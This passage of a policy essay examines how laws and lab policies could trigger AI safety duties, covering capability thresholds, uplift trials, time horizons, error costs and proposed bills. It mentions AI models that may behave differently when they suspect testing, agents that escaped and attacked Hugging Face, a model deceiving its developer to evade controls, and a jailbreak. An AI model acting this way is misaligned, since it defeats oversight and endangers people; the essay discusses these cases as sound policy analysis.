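|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | "Significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use them | Someone with a science degree, for example | Filters on the model's answers, access controls, a continuing search for ways around them, protection against theft |
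| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" they require | One of a few hundred leading specialists | The same protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers |
| Anthropic, AI research | "Fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or cause "dramatic acceleration" | The whole research staff, or nobody | Logs of all critical development work, security research, tougher tests, outside review |
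| OpenAI, biology, High | Give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Someone with basic relevant training | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| OpenAI, hacking, High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks | Nobody | Much the same |
| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | Build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened systems, or invent and carry out new attacks on hardened targets | Nobody | Not specified in advance |
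| OpenAI, AI research, High | Help each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | A mid-career research engineer | Security controls |
| Google DeepMind, biology and hacking | Give attackers enough help to add severe expected harm | In biology, people with low to medium resources | Tighter security, and a safety review before outside release |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates, or fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Nobody, or a research team | The same, with a review before large-scale internal use as well |

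Google DeepMind has since merged its thresholds for AI research with those for misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's April 2026 version. The analysis is positive about a new set of tracked capability levels but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

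Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. That omission became important in April 2026.

### People as the ones helped

Several of these thresholds mention humans, but not as a standard for the machine to match. The biology thresholds depend on "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Researchers can measure this in a trial. They give one group of novices the model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare the results:

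Uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

Anthropic ran a small trial of this kind for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group without the model averaged 25% and the group with it averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory, so the result was evidence about only part of the danger.

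The choice of reference person still affects how soon the trigger imposes a duty. A model that explains textbook methods may help a chemistry graduate a great deal without helping a weapons specialist at all. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but could not replace rare expert talent, so the model was above the company's lower biology threshold and below the higher one. A trigger based on "uplift" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is being helped.

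The comparison also needs a fixed date. If researchers compared each new model with the previous one, every step might look small even as the total grew very large. For new weapons, Anthropic therefore compares a team that has the model with a team in a world where the best AI is from 2023.

### The last tenth of a job

Thresholds for AI research mostly treat people as workers the model might replace. In 2025 Anthropic's policy had a threshold for what its version history calls "the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work" (Anthropic, 2026). That threshold compared the model with one junior researcher, and any competent junior researcher would have met it. The current threshold refers to all of the company's research scientists and engineers. No single employee could meet it, because it pools many people's abilities, as OpenAI's charter does.

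The word "fully" is a problem even if the reference human is a single junior employee. To fully automate a job, a model has to do every task in it, so the threshold is an all-domains rule applied to a job instead of a mind. A model that did nine-tenths of the work would stay below the threshold, although it might already have completely changed the pace of research.

Suppose agents do a share f of a project in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then speeds up by a factor of

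1 / (1 − f)

Automating four-fifths of the work makes it go five times as fast, and automating nine-tenths makes it go ten times as fast. A fivefold speedup would be enough for one of the conditions in OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research, which is a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The formula overestimates the speedup, since researchers also have to wait for experiments to run and for chips to become free. But it shows that research can speed up greatly before it is fully automated.

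OpenAI's own measurements are a good test of the wording. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimated that its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks handed to them in October that would take a person two to four hours. They had completed 23% in March. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| All research tasks of two to four hours | 46% |
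| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

These agents would meet a trigger that required success on 40% of tasks overall, but they would fail one that required 40% in each kind of work, because of the serving code. They would fail a trigger that required full automation in every kind of work, as they would have in March, so that trigger wouldn't reflect the doubling in tasks completed over seven months.

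The 46% figure has its own problems as a trigger. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over and probably pick those that suit an agent, so the share of all research work that agents can do may be lower. The figure could also stay flat while agents improved if researchers gave them harder tasks. A company could do this deliberately to stay below a threshold. A fixed set of tasks, drawn at random from real work, would be harder to manipulate.

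Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI maintains humans are still central to AI development. He also reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Both can be true, because people may be indispensable to the work long after agents have started to change its speed.

### How long a task a model can finish

An examiner can measure how much of a job a model can do in one go, rather than treating the job as done or not done. Anthropic used to have a checkpoint of this type. If a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, Anthropic considered that enough to rule out that the model had reached its AI research threshold.

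METR turned the idea into a continuous measure, the time horizon, which Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR runs the model on many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and that chance is one half.

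For an imaginary model with a horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.6, the curve gives these results:

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | about 3 hours |
| 99% | about 5 minutes |

A law could describe this model as able to do two days' work or five minutes' work, depending on the success rate the law required. A 50 per cent success rate may be enough for a hacker, who can try again after a failure, but it would be far too low for a pharmacist.

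The human times come from people with relevant experience who attempt the same tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of their times when they succeed. If one person finishes in two hours, another finishes in eight and a third gives up after ten, METR counts the task as a four-hour task (the square root of 2 × 8) and leaves out the third person's attempt. If nobody succeeds, METR estimates the time.

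Such failures were common. In the original study, 286 of METR's 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. So a "four-hour task" is one that takes about four hours for the people who complete it, and many qualified people do not. Some probably gave up for lack of time or patience rather than skill, but the rule "succeeds at every task" would still exclude many of these professionals. Leaving out the failures also tends to make the tasks, and therefore a model's horizon, look shorter, because slow workers are more likely to run out of time.

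The measure becomes less precise as models improve. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks left that the model reliably failed. If a trigger had been set at 24 hours, a regulator could not have known whether the model had reached it. In the title of a November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to ...".

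Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to build. If three people each attempted a hundred month-long tasks, METR would need 25 person-years of skilled labour, and the models would improve in the meantime.

### Paid work

GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, compares models' work with that of professionals. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Typical tasks are to produce a legal brief, a nursing care plan or an engineering drawing. Another expert from the same occupation compares the model's work with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls it a tie.

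Two equally good professionals would each win half of the comparisons that weren't ties, so that is a natural definition of parity. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

No individual could match the professionals in every occupation GDPval covers, because a nurse would lose to the lawyers on legal briefs and to the engineers on drawings. But GDPval averages results across occupations, so a model can do badly in one and still score well overall. It leaves out manual work and gives full instructions for each task, whereas real employees often have to find out what the client wants. A government might sensibly use a score like this to start a retraining programme, since the need for one depends on how many kinds of work are affected. The score would be a poor trigger for security measures,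 because how well a model writes care plans doesn't show whether it could take down a hospital's network.

### Measuring the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can also be met without AI replacing anyone, if there is "dramatic acceleration." This means that the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The baseline is both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate it saw before such help, over at least three generations of models.

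"Double" here means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example of a baseline year, compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Twice that rate would be a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

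A July 2026 revision narrowed the condition. The threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much, leaving the overall pace constant. Anthropic made the change because it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and a constant pace is little sign of that. The narrower condition could miss a case in which researchers come to depend on AI for most of their work with no visible change in the trend. The pace could then jump as soon as the other obstacles eased.

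By autumn, measured progress was very close to the threshold. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found models improving at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The threshold was exactly two, so the choice of analysis could determine whether it was met.

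Informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read the published evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

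In a November 10 filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. So Anthropic had met the condition about pace but not the one about replacing its whole staff. If its policy had contained only the "fully substitute" condition, Anthropic would not have met the threshold.

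The trigger is met earlier if expectations count. Zinner points out that benchmark trends reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic had admitted that it noticed one only afterwards. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

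Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. GovAI notes that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic now promises to delay development mainly where it has a clear lead or where its competitors have strong protections. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security could catch up. Its policy allows such a pause but does not require it.

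### Two hacking cases from 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks, with no human help. thezvi's *Claude Mythos* compares the restricted release with OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's delay rested on general caution, whereas Mythos posed a specific danger, because general sale would have let anyone with a credit card buy attacks on most of the world's software.

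Nobody had to decide whether Mythos Preview was AGI. A law that took effect only when a developer or a panel declared AGI would not have covered the model.

Anthropic's own thresholds did not cover it either. The model's system card stated that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". In the discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* on the forum LessWrong, one reading was that the policy had failed to hold back a dangerous release. A commenter preferred a milder reading, that the model posed a particular threat of a kind the policy was not written for. On both readings, the policy had no hacking threshold and Anthropic acted anyway. That is reassuring about Anthropic in April 2026, but a less careful company could have released the model without breaking the same policy.

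In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and concluded that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Defenders planning by the trend would have expected such attacks in about November. The restriction gave them back some of that time, and its downside was fairly small because Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use on June 9, with safeguards that diverted some requests to a weaker model.

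In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level of its hacking threshold. A model can reach that level by meeting either of two strict conditions. The first requires exploits "of all severity levels" that work on "many" hardened systems "without human intervention", so a model that needed a person for one step would not meet it. The second requires the model to invent and carry out new attacks when given only a goal.

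The trigger worked because of where the burden of proof lay. OpenAI acted because it could not show that Astra was below the threshold, and did not wait for proof that Astra was above it. This approach produces more false alarms and fewer misses, and it partly makes up for a definition that a dangerous system could fail to meet.

OpenAI then moved tests into isolated environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and monitored all its work as an agent, including during training. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. OpenAI had to decide much of this at short notice because its framework had not specified a response to Critical capabilities when *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* appeared. Astra went on sale about a month later.

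A company that writes its own thresholds can also change them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects that if a model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way, the laboratory will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects laboratories to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. He would still prefer them to honour thresholds that seem not to matter, and he has a point, because outsiders can't tell whether a revision is sensible or just convenient. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed its AI research threshold. Two weeks later it completely rewrote its policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. Anthropic said it made the change because no single developer can keep the whole industry safe.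 That is a serious argument, but given the timing, a legislature might not want to leave the wording to the developer.

### What a test can miss

Capability tests cover only the dangers somebody thought of. A developer that tests for biology and research automation will learn little about persuasion or fraud. Testing one agent on its own also may not show what many agents can do together, and the attack on Hugging Face involved more than a thousand.

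A test can also understate what a model can do, because the result depends on how hard the testers try. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or giving it several attempts and keeping the best. Several attempts can make a huge difference. If a model succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

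1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds on 25% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. The real chance is lower, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. But a hacker needs only one success and can usually tell which attempt worked, so a single-attempt score of 25% is not reassuring.

The reverse problem appears when models get nearly everything right. A low score can help show that a model is below a threshold, but once all the capable models pass, the test can't separate the dangerous ones from the rest. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had reached this point. The company had to rely more on judgement and had become less confident that the risk was low.

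The blogger also describes a case in which the trigger worked but the safeguard it started did not. Anthropic had correctly put its models above the lower biology threshold and added filters, but for eleven months it failed to notice a gap in the filters that no capability test would have revealed.

Finally, a score is harder to interpret if the model suspects that it is being tested, because it may behave better than it would in ordinary use or perform worse than it can. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limits of its assessment and notes that it may be more common than the company believes. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in nearly all of the Institute's alignment evaluations. Suspicion doesn't prove that a model changed its behaviour, but it weakens a reassuring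 result more than a worrying one, because a model that carries out a dangerous task during a test has shown that it can, whatever it suspected.

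## Choosing and combining triggers

Ability lists, compute counts and capability tests all let some dangerous systems through, and some of them also catch harmless ones. Which mistakes are tolerable depends on the duty. A hacking score that is ample reason to ask a company for a report is a poor reason to send its engineers to prison. A drafter therefore does better to start from the harm and the duty than from a definition of AI, and can work in this order:

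1. Name the harm and the duty. "Superintelligence" is not a harm. "Criminals shutting down hospital networks with a model's help" is one, and it suggests a duty to test for that skill and to add safeguards before release.
2. Choose what to measure. The best choice is whatever lies closest to the harm and can still give an answer in time.
3. Set the bar from the cost of errors, by estimating what a miss and a false alarm would each cost under this particular duty.
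4. Decide who measures, and whether they do it before training, before staff use the model or before the public does.
5. Fix a date for review, and decide what happens if nobody carries it out.

A comparison with people belongs in step 2, and only for some harms. If legislators want to help workers once machines can do many different jobs, breadth is part of the harm, so a score across many occupations is a sensible measure, but that score isn't a sensible measure for hacking. The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill fear machines that people can't control, but their human-performance test measures how well a machine thinks.

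### The cost of each error

Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If officials act, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p) × F. If they do nothing, it is p × M. Acting is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If failing to act against a dangerous system is as bad as acting against a harmless one, officials should act when the probability that a system is dangerous is above 50%. If failing to act is 99 times as bad, they should act above 1%, so they should sometimes act against a system that is almost certainly harmless.

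M is the harm that the duty would have prevented, which may be much less than the total harm the system could do. Suppose a dangerous system would cause $1 billion of damage. If a report would lead officials to prevent that damage one time in ten, a missing report costs $100 million on average. If a two-week halt in sales would give the developer time to fix the problem nine times in ten, failing to order the halt costs $900 million on average.

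| Duty | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a report | $200,000 of staff time | $100 million | 0.2% |
| Halt sales for two weeks | $100 million of lost business | $900 million | 10% |
| Prison for the builders | 10 | 1 | 91% |

Dollars are a poor unit for the last row, so it uses the view of the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss.

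At 1%, an order to stop is a better response than prison, even when a system could kill millions of people and M is therefore very large. The order switches the system off, which imprisoning its builders doesn't do, and it does much less harm if it turns out to be a mistake. The threat of prison can still deter people from building such a system, but a law keeps much of that deterrent if it punishes anyone who defies the order.

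Turning a test result into a probability of danger requires knowing the test's error rates and how common dangerous systems are. Imagine 1,000 systems, of which 20 are dangerous, and a test that flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. It flags 18 dangerous systems and 98 harmless ones, so a flagged system has about a 16% chance of being dangerous. On the invented figures, that is high enough to justify a halt in sales but far too low to justify prison. Of the 884 systems that pass the test, two are dangerous, or about 0.23%. That is just above the threshold for a report, so every developer in this example should file one, whatever the test found.

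Nobody knows the real share of dangerous systems, and informed people's estimates of p and M differ enormously. The rule can't settle these disagreements, but people who use it have to state which number they disagree about.

### Four invented systems

In the next table, "dangerous" means able to help substantially with a large cyberattack or a biological weapon. The ability list requires full marks in ten domains, the compute threshold is 10^26 operations, and the capability test covers hacking and biology.

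| System | Dangerous? | Ability list | Compute threshold | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad assistant, expert at hacking, with no lasting memory (3 × 10^26) | Yes | **Miss** | Correct | Correct |
| Hacking specialist (4 × 10^25) | Yes | **Miss** | **Miss** | Correct |
| Small model distilled from a strong one, skilled in biology (5 × 10^23) | Yes | **Miss** | **Miss** | Correct if anyone tests it, otherwise a **miss** |
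| Very large model trained on poor data (2 × 10^26) | No | Correct | **False alarm** | Correct |

No system in the table meets the ability list, so the list gives the right result only for the harmless model. Lowering the pass mark to an average of 50% would probably catch the broad assistant, since GPT-5 scored 57%, but a specialist could still score below it. Lowering the compute threshold to the EU's 10^25 would catch the hacking specialist but still miss the distilled model.

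The capability test does best partly because the table defines danger as the two things the test measures. The test also works only if somebody runs it. If a law requires tests only above 10^26 operations, a small company that distils a model has no duty to test it. Using compute as a first filter would therefore reduce the capability test to one correct catch out of three.

### Requiring both tests or accepting either

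Drafters can join two tests with "and" or "or", and the choice affects how many dangerous systems the trigger catches. Suppose one test catches 90% of dangerous systems, another catches 80%, and their errors are independent. A trigger that requires both catches 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. A trigger that accepts either misses only the systems that both tests miss, 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, so it catches 98%.

The price is more false alarms. If each test also flags 10% of harmless systems, the results for the same 1,000 systems are:

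| Rule | Dangerous systems caught, of 20 | Dangerous systems missed | False alarms, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90% test alone | 18 | 2 | 98 |
| Both tests | 14.4 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Either test | 19.6 | 0.4 | 186.2 |

The best rule is the one with the lowest total when its misses are multiplied by M and its false alarms by F. Requiring both tests is best if a miss is less than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. Accepting either test is best if a miss is more than about 55 times as bad, and the 90% test alone is best in between. In the earlier example, a missed report is 500 times as bad as a needless one, so a reporting duty should accept either test. A missed halt is only nine times as bad as a needless one, so officials who have both tests available should require both. Even a system that fails both tests has only about a 60% chance of being dangerous, which is well short of the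 certainty needed to send someone to prison.

It is optimistic to assume that the two tests miss cases independently, because a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them might get past both. If the weaker test misses everything the stronger one misses, triggering when either test is positive still catches only 90%. Combining different kinds of tests is safer. For example, an examination can be paired with a measure of training compute, which a model can't lower by behaving well in the examination.

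Existing proposals use both "and" and "or" rules. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, counts an event as a "critical safety incident" if it meets any one of four conditions. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that three of them require no injury or damage: someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, or the developer loses control of it. The post, which was not written by a lawyer, interprets the last condition as including any model that breaks out of its testing environment. The hack of Hugging Face would then presumably count, although it may have fallen outside SB 53 because nobody was hurt. An "or" rule this broad is reasonable when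 the duty is to report.

### Regulating companies instead of models

These tests all apply to one model at a time. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) prefer a trigger based on the company. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

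The sample defines that research partly by its aim, which is reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". It doesn't specify which humans are typical, but this familiar problem is milder here because the phrase describes what a company is trying to build, so nobody has to establish whether any system has reached that level. A company that advertises its pursuit of AGI could hardly deny having that aim, though a carmaker that spent $1 billion on self-driving software could more plausibly deny it.

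A company-based rule avoids having to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. It can also cover risks that aren't tied to any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples are a stolen algorithm, an employee who sabotages safety systems, and dozens or hundreds of small models working together. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their training methods.

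The best argument for a spending trigger is that it requires developers to test regardless of what they expect to find. If a law applies only once a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. That reason returns under a spending trigger if a bad test result leads to stricter duties, so someone outside the company should help run the tests.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a company could escape a spending rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. They argue that courts and bank regulators already look through such arrangements, and that with only five to ten American firms at the frontier, the trick would be obvious. They are more concerned that dangerous abilities may spread to much smaller developers, and admit that for risks behind the frontier, "we do not have any very good answer". A spending rule would miss the distilled model in the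 table if a small company made it.

A trigger can also combine the two approaches. Anthropic's (2026) Advanced AI Framework, published in June, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending option closes the gap that SB 53 leaves for well-funded start-ups with few sales. The framework would still exclude a rich company whose models all stay below 10^25 operations. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later.

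Another company-level measure is how a developer divides its computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log and classify every job on their chips, then publish the shares after an independent auditor has checked them. In their example, 64% of computing power goes to making models more capable. They would cap this share to slow development, but it could also trigger a legal duty, which a developer couldn't avoid by training many small models instead of one large one. Classifying the jobs is difficult because much safety research also makes models more capable, and Larsen and Dean concede that a crisp definition is hard to write.

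### Anthropic's proposed bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The model would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

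This trigger doesn't compare AI with a human, which is an advantage over a ban on superintelligence. Its thresholds are also typical. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American bills generally define catastrophic risk as more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts harms such as rights violations and disrupted infrastructure.

The word "imminent" is a problem because the danger can be large without any particular attack being close. A model that can help people make a biological weapon might do so next week, in three years or never, and by the time an attack is close, the attacker may already have what they needed from the model. Anthropic's own framework and California's law refer to a "material" risk instead.

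Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

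In the error-cost rule, that means counting F and leaving out M. If M is zero, the bar is 100%, and no evidence would be enough. A judge would surely give the danger some weight, since the whole case would be about it, but if the statute lists only the factors in F, the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress meant to leave out M.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He traced the casualty and damage figures to California law and said it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects the draft's order of events. He wants officials to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards,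 because some AI disasters can't be undone.

Cimino is worried about F and Mowshowitz about M, both with good reason. But the draft protects the developer at every step. If a dangerous model had an 80% chance of meeting each of five independent requirements, it would meet all five only 33% of the time. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Terry (2026) reported on December 1, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that Anthropic's chief executive had appealed to Congress again and that his proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside the company.

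### Official discretion

American officials have already blocked models without using any such test. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw Fable and the related Mythos model. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to take them down. Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that could expose Fable's hacking abilities. Both models returned on July 1.

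Discretion allows a fast response, even to a danger that no legislator foresaw, and leaves companies no definition to exploit. But without a published standard, nobody can tell whether the withdrawal was a false alarm, or whether a rival's model with the same weakness should have been withdrawn too. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that the process felt "very ad hoc" and that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market".

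ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* objects that the administration is holding back models on "unspecified criteria". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues for a statute instead. Although Mowshowitz wants to act first, he agrees that a formal procedure with a quick court challenge would be much better than what happened to Fable.

Short halts reconcile speed with fairness, because a false alarm costs more the longer it lasts. At the invented rate of $100 million a fortnight, a needless three-day halt costs about $21 million. If three days is long enough to obtain an order that would prevent the same $900 million of harm, officials should act when the probability of harm is above about 2%. A needless year-long halt would cost $2.6 billion, which would raise that threshold to about 74%. A law could therefore let officials stop a model for a few days on weak evidence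 and require much stronger evidence for each extension. Anthropic's June framework lists a similar option, emergency measures that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them.

### Who measures, and when the rule expires

Under Anthropic's October draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own fitness for the work. The laboratory could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The June framework included better ideas, such as licensing evaluators, funding them from a common pool, and assigning highly rated ones to companies at random. Random assignment addresses Bullock's worry most directly, because evaluators have little to gain from leniency if companies can't hire them for it.

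An article in Lawfare describes another possible examiner, a self-regulatory organisation like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Its rules would bind every frontier developer, and a company could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Members would understand the technology and could update tests quickly, but they would be writing rules for themselves, so the supervisor would need the power to overrule them.

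When to test a model depends on the harm. A test before public release is too late if agents can escape during internal use, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did. To catch that danger, an examiner has to test early versions during training and test again before staff give the model access to networks.

The review date should reflect how quickly the measure becomes outdated. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold each year, a compute threshold would be 36 times too high after two years. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that compute once looked dependable because larger training runs needed scarce chips and energy, and researchers could roughly predict what each run would produce. Those conditions belonged to one period of AI development, and a law that relies on such conditions should require someone to check whether they still hold. Anthropic's framework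 recommends a review at least once a year. Its October draft does not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

For the hacking example, a drafter might write two linked duties. Both would apply to any company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research or releases a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The company must let an examiner it did not choose run a published type of hacking test, with private questions, before staff connect the model to outside networks and again before release. It must report the results within 14 days. If the examiner can't rule out that the model could carry out a serious attack alone, the company must delay release for up to 21 days while a court reviews its safeguards. The tests expire after a year unless the agency renews or replaces them, but the duty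 to test continues, using the last set until a new one is ready. A small company's distilled model could still escape both duties, so the agency would also need the power to order a test of any model when it has specific evidence of danger.
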